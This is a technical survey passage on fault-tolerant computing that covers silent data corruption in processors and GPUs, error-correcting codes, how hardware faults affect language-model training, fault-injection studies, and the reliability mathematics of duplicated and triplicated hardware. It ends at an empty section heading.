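# Hardware replication, algorithmic redundancy and where to place checks in fault-tolerant computing

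## Faults, errors and the places where redundancy can go

Fault-tolerant computing is the branch of computer engineering that deals with machines that must keep giving correct results after something in them goes wrong. These machines rely mainly on redundancy, which means using more circuits, running time or stored information than the computation needs so that the machine can detect or correct errors. Engineers built the first fault-tolerant computers in the 1950s, and the methods matured in spacecraft and aircraft, where nobody could stop the machine for repairs. The methods are now also used in large data centres, because an operator with several hundred thousand processors will usually have some that compute incorrectly.

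The simplest form of redundancy is a second copy of the machine. A program can also run twice on the same machine, which takes more time instead of more hardware, and some algorithms can be checked with far less computation than it takes to run them. Each method catches some kinds of error and misses others, so none is best in general, and a designer has to start by identifying what can go wrong.

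A processor can make an arithmetic error that no log records, and the program then carries on with the wrong result. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5, and traces a real case from the data centres of Facebook (now Meta). A service there decompressed stored files on request. Before each decompression, it computed the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, the computed size was zero for some files with valid contents, so the service never wrote them to its output database, and the query system above it eventually reported data loss. The machine's own logs showed no errors. Engineers found that core 59 of its processor (a core is one of the units on a chip that execute programs) always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which is 156. The core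 correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52, but it gave 32,809 for 1.1^107, where the answer is 26,854. The software library computed x^y as 2^(y·log₂x), so calculating each of these powers involved a multiplication.

The standard vocabulary for such events comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause, here the defective circuit in core 59. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, here the 0 in place of 156. A failure is wrong service seen from outside, here the missing files. A fault may cause no error, and an error may cause no failure. The fault in core 59 was dormant, meaning it produced no error, while the core computed 1.1^52. An error can also disappear before it affects the service. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective servers at Google, gives the example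 of a wrong number that the program later multiplies by zero. Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The failure of core 59 was a fault for the decompression service, and the failure of that service was in turn a fault for the query system.

Authors use "fault", "error" and "failure" differently. Dongarra, Herault and Robert, in *Fault tolerance techniques for high-performance computing*, use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably, while *PHOENIX* (2026), on training large language models, reserves "error" for what has become visible to software.

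Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that hardware produces without any error signal. Based on reports from large data-centre operators, Vavelidou and colleagues estimate that roughly one device in a thousand has defects that cause it. Coverage is the share of errors of a stated kind that a check detects, so it depends on the kind of error as well as the check. Recomputing every file size on another machine would have covered nearly all of core 59's errors, while reading the system logs would have covered none. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. A bit-by-bit comparison of two correct results can produce one if the two machines added the same numbers in a different order and rounded differently.

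### Four kinds of fault

Running the calculation again, which most people would try first, would not have helped on core 59. When the engineers computed the same three powers three times, the core wrongly gave zero for the same two each time. Whether repetition helps depends on how long a fault lasts and on how many copies of the hardware or program contain it.

A transient fault occurs once. Typically, a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging releases charge in a transistor and flips a bit. The circuit takes no lasting damage, so a second run on the same hardware will almost certainly give the correct result.

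An intermittent fault comes and goes on the same device. A second run may expose it, but the device will err again, so the designer also needs a record of which device disagreed and a spare to put in its place. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) adds that intermittent faults are often early signs of permanent ones. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more widely, for any fault that nobody can reproduce reliably, elusive software bugs included.)

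A permanent fault is always present in the device, and the safe comparison is therefore with a different device.

A design fault is a mistake in the specification, the program or the circuit design. Every identical copy contains it, so only a comparison between versions with different designs can reveal it reliably. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a Google system for finding bad processors, distinguishes logic bugs, which are design faults shared by a whole processor model or revision, from electrical defects, which affect one chip or a few. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as protection against physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently, but call for separate designs to protect against design faults that reproduce reliably. For elusive design faults, which depend on a rare combination of circumstances, they consider it adequate to return to an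 earlier state and try again.

A permanent fault need not produce a constant error, so permanent and intermittent faults are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. In a simulation of an open-source processor, Vavelidou and colleagues permanently forced on the control signal that marks an operand as ready, then ran a program that multiplies the same two numbers twice in a row. The first multiplication started before one of the numbers had arrived from memory and used zero instead. By the second, the number had arrived and the result was correct. The same group found such inconsistent errors on real defective servers, so repetition on one device can sometimes catch a permanent fault. It is harder to say how often, because their tool works mainly by comparing two executions of one instruction and so misses defects like that of core 59, where both executions give the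 same wrong answer. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also studies permanent faults, in graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI work), with particular attention to their intermittent effects.

### The layers of a system

Designers can add redundancy at any level between the transistor and the person who reads the result. The table gives one example for each level, from the bottom up, and something that each example fails to catch.

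| Layer | An example of redundancy | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Three copies of a storage cell feed a majority gate | A mistake in the cell's design |
| Memory and links | Check bits travel with each word of data | Values that were wrong before they arrived |
| Processor | Two cores execute the same instructions in step, and a comparator stops them if they differ | Bugs in the program or in the common core design |
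| Operating system or runtime | The system saves a copy of a running program at intervals and restores it after a crash | Errors that cause no crash |
| Algorithm | A matrix multiplication carries checksums along with the data | Errors in steps outside the multiplication |
| Application | A service compares a decompressed file with a fingerprint taken before compression | A file that was already wrong at that point |
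| User | An analyst works out a figure again from separate records | Whatever the analyst has no reason to doubt |

Dongarra and colleagues call a method general-purpose if it detects and corrects problems at one level and hides them from the levels above. Such a method requires no work from the programmer, but it cannot use knowledge of what the application is for. An end-to-end check runs at the application layer. Somebody has to write it for that application, but it tests the result the application will use, whichever layer below went wrong.

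### What an error-correcting code protects

The most widespread redundancy in the table is the error-correcting code (ECC), a set of extra bits stored or sent with data so that hardware can detect or correct flipped bits. The common version corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. *Strix* (2026), a design for protecting AI accelerators, describes this version, which numbers the bits of the word in binary, starting from 1. One parity bit records whether the count of ones is odd or even among the positions whose binary number ends in 1 (positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on). Another does the same for the positions with a 1 in the second-last place (2, 3, 6, 7 and so on), another for the third-last place, and a global parity bit covers all the bits.

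If bit 3 flips, two of the groups no longer match their parity bits, because 3 is 011 in binary. The pattern of mismatches is also 011, which gives the position of the error, and the circuit flips that bit back. If bits 3 and 5 flip together, the pattern is 110, which wrongly indicates bit 6. However, two flips leave the global parity unchanged, so a mismatch in the groups without one in the global bit marks the word as uncorrectable. Three flips can defeat the scheme, because the global parity then fails just as it does for one flip, and the circuit may flip a bit that was right.

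A word of α bits needs ⌈log₂(α+1)⌉ + 1 check bits. A 64-bit word therefore needs 8, an overhead of 12.5%, and longer words need proportionally fewer. *GPUThor* (2026), a study of attacks that deliberately flip memory bits, cites analyses that found some NVIDIA workstation GPUs store 2 bytes of error-correcting code (ECC) for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip memory without ECC has 50,000 radiation-induced failures per billion device-hours, or about one every 20,000 hours, and that ECC reduces this rate a thousandfold.

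All of that concerns bits stored in a memory or moving along a wire. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains why arithmetic is different. When a particle strikes the logic that multiplies and adds, it flips a bit of the running sum inside a circuit that stores nothing and has no check bits to compare. The GPU then writes the wrong sum through its ECC-protected caches into its ECC-protected memory. If 2 × 3 came out as 5, the memory would compute check bits for the 5 and store the two together. Every later read would find that they match, because ECC tests only whether a value has changed since the memory received it. A check that catches the error has to multiply 2 and 3 again or use some property that their product must have.

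### Detecting, masking and recovering

When one bit flips in a GPU with ECC, the hardware corrects it and the program continues unaffected, which is called masking. When two bits flip, the hardware can only detect the error. *GPUThor* reports that on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs, such an error aborts every running program and leaves the device unusable until it is reset. Recovery, the return to a correct state, then usually relies on checkpoint and rollback, in which software saves the program's state at intervals and restarts the program from a saved copy.

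Avižienis and colleagues point out that masking can hide a gradual loss of redundancy until none is left, so practical systems generally detect errors as well as mask them. A GPU's running count of corrected errors gives operators that kind of warning. Rollback has a different weakness, in that something must trigger it. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) observes that most system software implicitly assumes "fail-stop" hardware, which either works or halts. Core 59 kept running despite its error, so nothing triggered a rollback, and a checkpoint taken in the meantime could have preserved the wrong value along with everything else.

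Three techniques recur throughout the field. Dual modular redundancy (DMR) runs a computation twice and compares the results, which detects a mismatch but does not show which copy is wrong. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs it three times and takes the majority result, which masks one wrong copy. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks a mathematical property of the computation, such as a checksum that a correct matrix product must satisfy, instead of repeating the computation.

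### Comparing the options

These techniques can be compared by four quantities: extra hardware, extra time or energy, coverage by fault type, and engineering effort. ECC does well on most of them. It uses a few per cent of memory and requires almost no work from the programmer. Its coverage is excellent for single flipped bits in storage, but it does not detect wrong arithmetic. Running the file-size calculation again on another machine would have doubled the computation, but it would have exposed the defect in core 59. Checkpointing trades engineering effort against time. According to Dongarra and colleagues, an operating system can save any program without the programmer's help, but it has to copy the whole memory, while a routine written for one application often saves orders of magnitude less data. Coverage has to be listed separately for each kind of fault, because a single percentage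 would hide the fact that a method with near-perfect coverage of transient faults may have no coverage of design faults.

Every entry in that list assumes some kind of independence. Avižienis and colleagues trace gaps in coverage partly to flaws in the checking mechanism itself and partly to cases where copies that the designer assumed were independent fail together. The decompression service did check that the file size was greater than zero, but the size came from core 59, so the test turned a wrong number into a missing file. A second run on core 59 would have produced the same wrong size. A second processor of the same model would have exposed the defect, but it would have repeated any design mistake that the two chips share. When one AI model reviews another's output, the designer also has to ask how independent the check is from what it checks, since both models may have learned the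 same mistake.

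## Finding out which hardware faults occur

Before choosing any redundancy, a designer lists the faults to expect, noting which part of the machine each one affects, how long it lasts, what errors it produces and how often. The evidence comes from operators of large fleets, who record which of their devices have gone wrong, and from researchers who inject faults, meaning that they deliberately corrupt a simulated circuit or a running program and observe the result. Fleet records should come first, because researchers can inject only the faults they have thought of. Injection is better for showing what one fault does while everything else stays the same.

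### What operators have found in their fleets

Two papers from 2021 drew attention to silent data corruption as a problem across whole fleets of machines. Dixit and colleagues traced a case at Facebook to one processor core, core 59, and Hochschild and colleagues described cores with similar defects at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the finding that the errors come from defects in particular devices and appear at certain temperatures or levels of load.

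*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on crash-safe storage, reports second-hand that Meta has since put the share of affected machines at about one in 1,000. Vavelidou and colleagues estimated the same rate for devices, but they also drew on operators' reports, so the two figures may not be independent. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs with eight to a server, one machine in 1,000 means one or two bad servers, while one device in 1,000 means ten bad GPUs.

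Operators of large training runs count interruptions instead of faulty devices. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that silent corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption and other numerical problems. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces a series of sudden training disturbances to one faulty GPU. Radiation would strike a different machine each time, so repeated incidents on the same few machines indicate permanent or intermittent faults.

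### Twenty-three defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such devices in *SDCs in the Wild*. They examined 23 GPUs with confirmed silent corruption from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed numerical checks in offline tests that ran production workloads. The other 13 had interrupted training jobs, and engineers usually suspected a software bug first.

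One GPU made an error while a program was counting how many pieces of text to send to each part of a model. The program crashed at a later operation, where the code was correct, with a message about mismatched sizes. In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint and watched the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4, then jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 at different steps from before, whereas a software bug would normally make it jump at the same step each time.

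Burn-in, the testing before a GPU enters service, found only 25% of the confirmed cases. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% around one year. (These percentages give whole numbers of devices out of 40, the total ByteDance had identified by publication, but not out of 23.) Once a GPU began to make errors, its error rate typically rose. The vendor's analysis suggests that repeated heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that these faults come from wear rather than manufacturing defects. The dates alone are weaker evidence of wear than they seem, because they record when somebody noticed a fault, and a rare fault might have been present for months. However, Ma and colleagues confirm that some of the defective servers they studied were healthy at first and began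 to fail tests only after some training.

The faults were spread over different parts of the chip. For each of the 23 GPUs, the researchers recorded the first kernel (a program that runs on a GPU) to give a wrong result. Matrix multiplication and a routine for models divided into "experts" accounted for about four GPUs each, an attention routine for three, and six other types of kernel for two each. They then tested matrix multiplication in six number formats on four of the GPUs. Three gave wrong results in 32-bit floating point and three in 64-bit, both of which run on the GPU's general arithmetic units. Two also failed in two of the formats that run on tensor cores, which are units built for matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the 16-bit formats common in training, so a stress test that multiplied only 16-bit matrices would have passed all of them. Zheng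 and colleagues suggest that high-precision units fail more because they are larger. Four GPUs are too few to establish that, but the results show that a test has to cover every format the workload uses.

Errors also depended on the input. The researchers repeated a 32-bit matrix multiplication on three GPUs with input values of different sizes. Two GPUs gave wrong results across the whole range of values, and the third did so only in certain bands. The third GPU's errors changed results by less than 0.001, which later operations could easily absorb.

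To measure how often each fault appeared, the researchers reran the workload that had exposed it, in a set-up where healthy hardware produces identical bits every time. The share of reruns with a wrong result ranged from 100% to 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. They estimate that at a rate of one in 10,000, finding a single bad GPU by rerunning the training job would take almost three times the computation of the whole training run. Their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, is designed to reduce that computation. Error registers, performance counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs, and ECC error counts did not correlate with the corruption.

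Operators usually search for bad GPUs with synthetic tests, such as long loops of matrix multiplication. Standard hardware diagnostics caught 30% of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs, and the stress test GPU-Burn caught 20%. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, caught the most of the synthetic tests, at 37.5%. Replaying the production workload caught all of them, but this result is partly circular because ByteDance counted a GPU as defective only after a test or a replay had confirmed it. The total excludes GPUs with faults that no method exposed, so the real miss rates are probably higher.

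Close measurement can also suppress a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rate fell on two GPUs, and new anomalies appeared. Ma and colleagues found that one server rarely produced errors when they compared its results after every part of a layer, but produced errors at every step when they compared only once per step. They attributed the difference to the extra comparisons, which left the chips less busy.

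The fault list for a training cluster should therefore start with an arithmetic fault in a single GPU. Such a fault may appear a year into service, causes errors only in certain kernels and for certain inputs, tends to get worse and raises no alarm. ECC does not detect it, and burn-in catches perhaps a quarter of cases.

### What corruption does to a model in training

Language models are trained in steps. In the forward pass, the model predicts text and the software computes the loss. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). An optimiser then changes the weights, so an error anywhere in a step can enter them and stay there.

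The best evidence on real defects comes from Ma and colleagues at Harvard University and Amazon Web Services. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption and trained models on each one alongside a healthy server. The compiler fixed the order of every instruction, so any difference between the two results came from the defect. In one experiment, they overwrote the defective server's results with correct ones after each part of a layer to stop errors from accumulating. In another, they overwrote only the weights, once per step, and in a third, they let errors accumulate.

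With correction after every part of a layer, 12 of the 15 servers produced wrong values. The worst server got an average of 2.9% of the values wrong in the forward computation of attention, the part of a layer that relates words to one another. The server with the lowest error rate got fewer than one value in 10¹⁴ wrong. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large. The gradients were less affected, and their error never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

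When errors could accumulate, the loss on a faulty server stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy server, but its weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most faulty servers, even though their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues infer that a hardware error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the optimization problem determines how quickly the two paths separate.

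They also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy server, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had come in another order. However, with one of the question sets, the loss jumped on several servers. On one of these, the jump came near the end of training and the final model scored zero.

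These experiments could overstate the effect of hardware faults on training, because each defective server trained a whole model by itself, with no healthy machines to dilute its errors. They could also understate it, because the pre-training runs were short and all 15 servers had failed a test, so the sample excludes faults that tests miss.

Fault injection lets researchers choose which layer a fault affects and how often it occurs, which they can't do with a real defect. Three studies from 2026 used it on language models: *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao), *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues) and *LLM-PRISM*. Their main experiments compare as follows.

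| Study | Injected error | Models | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | One chosen bit flip in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction | 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, one GPU | From every step to one step in 1,000 |
| Xia and colleagues | Four random bit flips in each of 100,000 values from one part of a layer | 124 and 135 million weights | 1% of steps |
| *LLM-PRISM* | Error patterns from a simulation of permanent faults in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU | 124 and 355 million weights, 16 GPUs, 7,664 runs | From 0.1% to 100% of steps |

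The damage from a bit flip depends first on which bit it hits. A BF16 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set its scale, and seven mantissa bits, which hold its digits. Xia and colleagues give the effect of flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0:

|flipped value| / |original value| = 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, or 2^(−2^j) if it was 1.

A flip from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the number by 256 in exponent bit 3, by 65,536 in bit 4 and by about 4.3 billion in bit 5. This fits the measurements by Altenbernd and colleagues, in which flips in the mantissa, the sign and the three lowest exponent bits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flips in bits 3 and 4 raised the loss, and flips in bits 5 to 7 produced NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result.

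Errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors in the forward pass, raising the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Training software normally limits such jumps by clipping, which multiplies any gradient whose size G exceeds a limit τ by τ/G. But if G is infinite, that factor is zero, and the whole step's gradient becomes zero. When many GPUs train a model together, they usually combine their gradients before clipping, so Altenbernd and colleagues reason that one faulty GPU could waste a step's work on thousands of others, though they tested only a single GPU.

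The frequency of errors mattered as much as their position. In runs of 1,000 steps with a fault-free loss of 4.30, errors at every step raised the loss to 7.38, errors in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77, and errors in one step out of 1,000 left it at 4.30. In runs of 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps, the loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 for the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest, which was equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training. Altenbernd and colleagues describe these runs as stress tests, with higher fault rates than real training systems have.

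The jump in loss that an error causes during training can be a poor guide to its lasting effect, depending on where the error occurs. Xia and colleagues compared the largest jump in loss during training with the difference that remained at the end. In the forward pass, errors in the queries and keys, which attention uses to determine which words to relate, caused only a small jump but left the largest final difference. Errors in most other parts of a layer caused bigger jumps, but later, correct steps mostly repaired them. A monitor that relies on jumps in the loss would therefore tend to miss the forward-pass errors with the most lasting effect.

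In *LLM-PRISM*, between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1% of the fault-free perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). Faults that struck in 1% of steps or fewer had no distinguishable effect on perplexity. Some of the other runs crashed. In others, the loss jumped and did not recover, or settled at a worse level without a jump. In others still, the loss looked normal while the weights moved away from the correct ones, which the study calls gradual drift.

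The number format largely determined which of these happened. With the smaller model, 16.7% of FP16 runs crashed and 11.0% finished with altered perplexity. The figures were 26.9% and 6.3% for BF16, and 41.9% and 0.5% for the 8-bit format FP8. *LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient because perplexity varied least among the runs that finished, but this ranking leaves out the crashes. A designer could reasonably prefer FP8's behaviour even so, because an operator can see that a crashed run has gone wrong.

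The studies disagree about whether drift is harmful. *LLM-PRISM* found that models with near-normal perplexity after gradual drift scored measurably lower on two language tests. Ma and colleagues found differences no larger than those from reshuffling the data. Theirs is the more useful comparison, because reshuffling also produces different weights and nobody regards it as damage. Their result also comes from real defects. Even so, the model that scored zero shows that a normal loss for most of a run does not guarantee a usable model.

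### What an injected bit flip fails to imitate

The value of an injection study depends on how realistic its injected errors are, and the most common choice is to flip one random bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic this is. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, permanently fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small programs. In over three million hours of simulator time, they found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, with some 600 million wrong values.

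Just over half of those values were zeros, 48% were ordinary but wrong numbers, and only 1% were NaN or infinity, the values that software most often checks for. Fewer than 40% of these wrong numbers differed from the right one by a single bit, whereas earlier reports on ordinary processors gave 72% to 98%. Wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because a GPU handles data in groups that share circuits.

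A fault in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted relatively few values, while a fault in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of a whole processor block, mostly with zeros. Corruption of this second kind therefore belongs on the fault list, because a check that tolerates a few wrong values per matrix could fail completely when a large part of the matrix is zero.

None of the fault-injection studies of training fully reproduces this behavior. Altenbernd and colleagues flip single bits, which never zeroes a block of results, and they inject these flips into BF16 matrix multiplication, which all four GPUs in ByteDance's format test performed correctly. Xia and colleagues flip several bits but scatter the errors at random. *LLM-PRISM* comes closest because it replays patterns from simulated circuits, but it gives more weight to single-bit flips than to multi-bit ones.

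An experiment that flips every bit with equal probability could overstate or understate the harm from hardware faults. Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits flip least often, so such an experiment includes too many exponent flips, which are the ones that damage training. It also includes too few of the errors that wipe out many values at once.

The timing of faults is even harder to imitate. *LLM-PRISM* represents an intermittent fault as a fixed probability of error at each step, but real faults come in bursts. One of the servers Ma and colleagues studied trained without error for 450 steps before its weights began to diverge. A fixed probability also omits the gradual worsening that ByteDance observed.

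The simulation by Tung and colleagues also has gaps. It models signals stuck at 0 or 1, which are simpler faults than a circuit that has become slightly too slow, as a change in resistance might cause. They argue that both kinds of error look alike at the output because they travel through the same circuits, but this does not help to predict when a slow circuit will err. Many of the zeros also arose because the fault cancelled an operation that would have overwritten memory the test had set to zero. In a real training job, the same fault might leave old data there instead, which would be harder to notice.

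### Estimating how many incidents to expect

The fault list also needs a frequency for each fault. For silent corruption in training, one usable rate comes from AEGIS, a detector that researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance built to run during training. It detected 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, the period covered by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. A job on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days uses 10,000 × 60 × 24 = 14.4 million GPU-hours, so at the same rate the operator should expect

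18 × 14.4 / 35 ≈ 7.4

detected incidents, or about one every eight days. Chance alone leaves a wide margin. If incidents are independent, a count of 18 is compatible with a true average of roughly 11 to 28, which gives between 4 and 12 incidents for this job.

The Llama 3 incident rate is at the low end of the same range. The cluster had exactly 16,384 GPUs, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, so its 54 days amounted to 21.2 million GPU-hours. Six incidents in that time correspond to about four in 14.4 million GPU-hours.

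The estimate is a lower bound because it counts only detected incidents. If a detector catches a share c of all incidents, the true number is the detected number divided by c. For this job, that would be about 15 incidents if the detector caught half. Nobody knows c for a working fleet, because measuring it would require counting the missed incidents. The experiments on drift suggest that some missed incidents leave no visible trace in the loss.

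The rate may also differ in another fleet. Zheng and colleagues note that the timing of faults depends on the GPU generation, the cooling, the intensity of the work and the maintenance policy. If 40% of faults appear around one year after deployment, a cluster should see fewer incidents in its first months than a year later. The 37 interruptions on 32,000 GPUs came from only seven servers, so an operator who removes a bad server after its first incident will also record a much lower rate than one who takes weeks to find it.

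## Duplicating and triplicating hardware

A GPU with an arithmetic fault reports no error, but its results differ from those of a healthy GPU doing the same work. Comparing the results can therefore reveal a fault even when nobody knows which circuit is defective or which inputs trigger it. This requires at least one extra device. With a third device, the machine can also continue with the correct result, although three devices do not always last longer than one.

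### How a lockstep pair and a voting trio work

Lockstep is the strictest form of DMR. Two identical cores start in the same state and run from the same clock. In each cycle, both receive the same instructions, the same data from memory and the same interrupts (signals that make a processor switch to an urgent task). One core's outputs go to the rest of the chip. The other core's outputs go only to a comparator, which checks that the two sets match. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing the output pins in every cycle, so a wrong value triggers the alarm as soon as it leaves the core. The cores have to match exactly, because if one took an interrupt a cycle later than the other, the comparator would raise a false alarm even though both were working correctly.

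When the two cores' outputs differ, the processor usually leaves lockstep and starts a recovery, according to a 2014 article in Tech Briefs, a NASA magazine. Every program on the processor then has to wait until the cores are back in lockstep.

A TMR system adds a third core and replaces the comparator with a voter, which outputs the majority value of each output bit. *Trikarenos* (2024) describes a radiation-tolerant chip with three cores. When one core's output differs from the others, the voters pass on the majority value at once, so the wrong value never reaches memory. However, that core may still have wrong values in its registers. A recovery routine therefore makes all three cores write their internal state to memory through the voters, which correct it, and then load the corrected state back. This takes up to 700 clock cycles.

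If the fault is permanent, the same core will soon disagree again, and the system has to exclude it. The other two can continue as a lockstep pair. In *A Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) ARM® Cortex®-R5 Processor*, Iturbe, Venu and colleagues proposed a three-core version of the Cortex-R5 so that the system could keep working after an error. Arm, the British processor designer, already sold the Cortex-R5 as a lockstep pair.

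### The sphere of replication

The part of a machine that exists in more than one copy is called the sphere of replication. Anything that enters it, such as data from memory, has to reach every copy, and anything that leaves it has to go through the comparator or voter. In a lockstep processor, the sphere usually contains the cores but not the main memory, which relies on ECC. A single wire or circuit between the cores and the memory can therefore have no protection.

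*Who Checks the Checker?* (Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on a small microcontroller with three voting cores and ECC memory. Faults were injected at the outputs of the voters and ECC decoders, and 16.33% of them made the chip fail. The team then moved the ECC encoders into the sphere, so that each core encoded its own data and the voters compared encoded words. If an encoder makes a mistake, the other two cores outvote it. If a voter flips a bit, the word already carries check bits, so the next decoder corrects it. In the new design, 0.26% of the injected faults caused a failure, all through one status signal that went straight to an output pin.

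### When three units are better than one

The idea of a majority vote among three copies comes from John von Neumann, whose 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics* dealt with transient errors. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) applied the idea to permanent failures in computers that nobody could repair during use.

Let R be the probability that one unit works throughout a mission. Assume that the units fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system works if all three units work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to choose the unit that fails, each with probability R²(1 − R), so

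R_TMR = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.9, this gives 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, so the probability of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%. For R = 0.5, it gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the two extra units don't improve reliability. For R = 0.4, it gives 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than a single unit, because at least two of the three units are more likely to fail than a single unit is.

The benefit grows quickly as the units become more reliable. If each unit fails with probability q = 1 − R, the trio fails with probability 3q² − 2q³, or about 3q² when q is small. If each unit fails one time in a hundred, the trio fails about three times in ten thousand. Lyons and Vanderkulk conclude that redundancy supplements reliable components but can't replace them.

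R also falls with time. For a unit that fails at a constant rate and has a mean life of T, R(t) = e^(−t/T), and the formula becomes

R_TMR(t) = 3e^(−2t/T) − 2e^(−3t/T).

The mean life of the trio is the area under this curve, 3T/2 − 2T/3 = 5T/6, which is shorter than T, the mean life of one unit. Counting failures gives the same answer. With three units running, the first failure comes after T/3 on average. The vote then depends on both remaining units, and one of those fails after a further T/2 on average.

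Even so, TMR is the better choice for a short mission. If T is 1,000 hours, a single unit survives a 100-hour mission with probability 0.905 and a TMR system with probability 0.975, so TMR removes almost three-quarters of the risk. For a 1,000-hour mission, the probabilities are 0.368 and 0.306. The two are equal at T × ln 2, or 693 hours, when R has fallen to 0.5. A designer who compared only mean lives would reject TMR even for the 100-hour mission.

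If a failed unit returns to service after a short time r, a triplicated system fails only when a second unit fails during that time. With a mean time to failure of T per unit, some unit fails every T/3 on average, and the chance that one of the other two follows within r is about 2r/T, so the mean time to system failure is roughly T²/6r. For T of 1,000 hours and repairs that take one hour, this is about 167,000 hours, or 19 years, compared with 833 hours without repair. For transient faults, reloading the state of the disagreeing core counts as a repair, so reliability depends as much on the recovery routine as on the vote.

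### Where to put the voters

If a system has a single voter, it fails when the voter fails. With a voter that works with probability 0.99, the trio of 0.9 units has a reliability of 0.972 × 0.99 = 0.962, still well above 0.9. But with units of 0.99, the same voter gives 0.9997 × 0.99 = 0.9897, slightly worse than one unit with no voter. For TMR to help, the voter's reliability must exceed 1/(3R − 2R²), where R is the reliability of each unit. Real voters usually meet this condition easily because they contain far fewer gates than the units they compare.

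Designers can also triplicate the voter. Each of the three voters receives all three outputs and feeds one copy of the next unit. A faulty voter then corrupts only one copy, and the next set of voters corrects the error. Eventually the three signals have to become one, for example at an output pin. When Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues triplicated nearly their whole microcontroller and injected faults into its logic gates, the few failures that remained came from the voters at the output pins.

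Once the voters are triplicated, the designer can divide the computer into many small modules and vote after each one. With three whole computers, one fault in each of two copies is enough to defeat the vote. With many modules, the two faults have to hit copies of the same module. If the unprotected computer has reliability R₀ and consists of m equal modules, and the voters that feed one copy of a module have reliability R_v, each copy works with probability p = R_v × R₀^(1/m), and the whole machine has reliability

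(3p² − 2p³)^m.

Lyons and Vanderkulk worked this out for a computer that has to run for as long as its own mean life, so that its unprotected reliability R₀ is 0.368. Triplicating the whole computer would lower that to 0.306. With perfect voters, dividing it into 10 modules gives 0.77 and dividing it into 60 gives 0.95. With a more realistic voter reliability R_v of 0.999, reaching 0.95 takes 67 modules and 3.2 times the equipment of the unprotected computer. Reliability peaks at 0.988, with 1,000 modules. Each module is then about as likely to fail as the voters that feed it, which implies that the voters take up as much hardware as the modules and that the machine is six times its original size. Dividing it further makes it less reliable because voter failures then dominate.

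These figures assume modules of equal reliability and a vote on every connection. Lyons and Vanderkulk admit that the logic of a real computer seldom allows such a regular design. But engineers did build similar computers. The one that guided the Saturn V Moon rocket used triplicated modules and triplicated voters.

### What replication costs on a chip

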